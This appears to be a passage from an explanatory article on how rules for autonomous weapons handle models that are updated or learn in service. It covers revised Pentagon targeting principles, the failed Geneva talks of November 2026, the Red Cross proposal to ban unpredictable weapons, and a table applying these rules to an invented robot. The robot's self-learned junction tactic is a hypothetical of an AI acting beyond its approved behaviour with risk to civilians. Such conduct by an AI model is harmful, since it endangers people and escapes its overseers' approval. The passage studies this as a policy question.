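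*Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. The principles envisage systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, whereas now a person starts it. They also call for unambiguous ethical guidelines but do not supply them. A person who only monitors an armed robot has to recognise an unfamiliar tactic while the robot is already carrying it out.

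Ukraine has much more experience with fast updates but has published less about how it approves them. When it opened its training platform, it gave no rule for retrained models. If an army following the American procedure had decided that new camouflage fell outside its earlier approval, it would have needed a waiver to match the speed of Ukraine's volunteers in 2022.

### The Geneva talks

International rules could require states to handle changes to approved weapons in similar ways. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to News' *Why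 is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Russian objections about procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

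The parties instead gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), but the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Until states adopt new rules, the convention does not require anyone to review an autonomous weapon after an update.

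Support was wider in New York, where 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for the negotiation of an instrument. They did so in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. No state can veto such a resolution, but it does not bind countries that reject a treaty. According to Головне в Україні, Ukraine was among the countries at the Geneva conference that supported or would accept a new protocol, even though it uses such weapons.

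### The proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Since 2021, it has defined unpredictable autonomous weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

This definition does not depend on whether a weapon learns in service. The supply robot can learn on board and still have only two choices, both foreseeable. KataGo had an unforeseen weakness even though its network was frozen. A ban on unpredictable weapons might therefore allow some that learn and prohibit some that do not.

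Deciding how much people must be able to predict is difficult. Users of an autonomous weapon often do not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. If the treaty required that knowledge, it would ban nearly every autonomous weapon, including the Harpy, whose instructions are fixed. If it required only a reliable average, an army could argue that a weapon is predictable even if it wrongly attacks civilians in 2 per cent of its strikes. A workable rule would probably have to combine a tested error rate with limits on where, when and against what the weapon may be used.

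The junction tactic shows why such limits matter. If the robot may operate only in an area without civilians, its users can predict the most important effects of almost any tactic it learns there. If it may operate anywhere along a public road, they would need to know how long it will wait, which vehicles will be nearby and whether its recognition model can tell them apart.

The United States, Russia and Israel have argued in earlier rounds of the talks that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It does, and it would forbid a robot to attack a civilian bus whatever route or tactic the robot had learned. But the law doesn't specify how many of an approved weapon's weights can change before it counts as a new weapon, or who must check it during a war. Another reason for resisting a ban, given in the revised American targeting doctrine, is that the speed of future warfare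 and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. This argument is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against the Red Cross's proposal, since an army has little use for a weapon whose effects its commanders cannot foresee.

### The three updates under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to the invented robot. The counter-drone memo would not cover a robot that hunts tanks, but its rule on repeated safety reviews could easily come to apply to other weapons.

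| Rule | Detector update | River route | Junction tactic | Who checks | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Tests required | Tests required | Tests required if on-board learning counts as a change to the system | The service, under the Pentagon's test chief | Whether on-board learning counts |
| Directive 3000.09, senior approval | Only if the new net is outside the first approval | Only if the river leads into an environment that officials did not approve | Unclear, because the robot is already in service | Three senior officials | What "substantially" means |
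| Counter-drone memo, if extended to the robot | Repeat safety review only if the change creates new risk | The same | The same, once somebody notices | The service, with a joint task force coordinating | Whether more of an old risk is a new one |
| Ukraine's announcement of its training platform | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given | Not stated | Whether a new model needs fresh approval |
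| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No duty yet | No duty yet | No duty yet | Nobody yet | Whether rules due by 2028 will be binding |
| Red Cross proposal | Permitted if effects stay predictable | Permitted if effects stay predictable | Banned unless limits keep its effects predictable | Presumably each state | How predictable is enough |

The detector update is the easiest case because engineers can give a reviewer the finished model before any robot uses it. The river route also comes as a finished model, but a reviewer who treats it as a routine software update may not check where the robots go.

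For the junction tactic, governments could require version approval, so that the robot could use what it had learned only after the change was tested. This would make the American rules on changes much easier to apply, but it would remove most of the speed that on-board learning is supposed to provide. A government that wanted to keep the speed would have to approve limits on the learning instead, and accept that some tactics within those limits will be new to everyone, including the officials who signed the approval.
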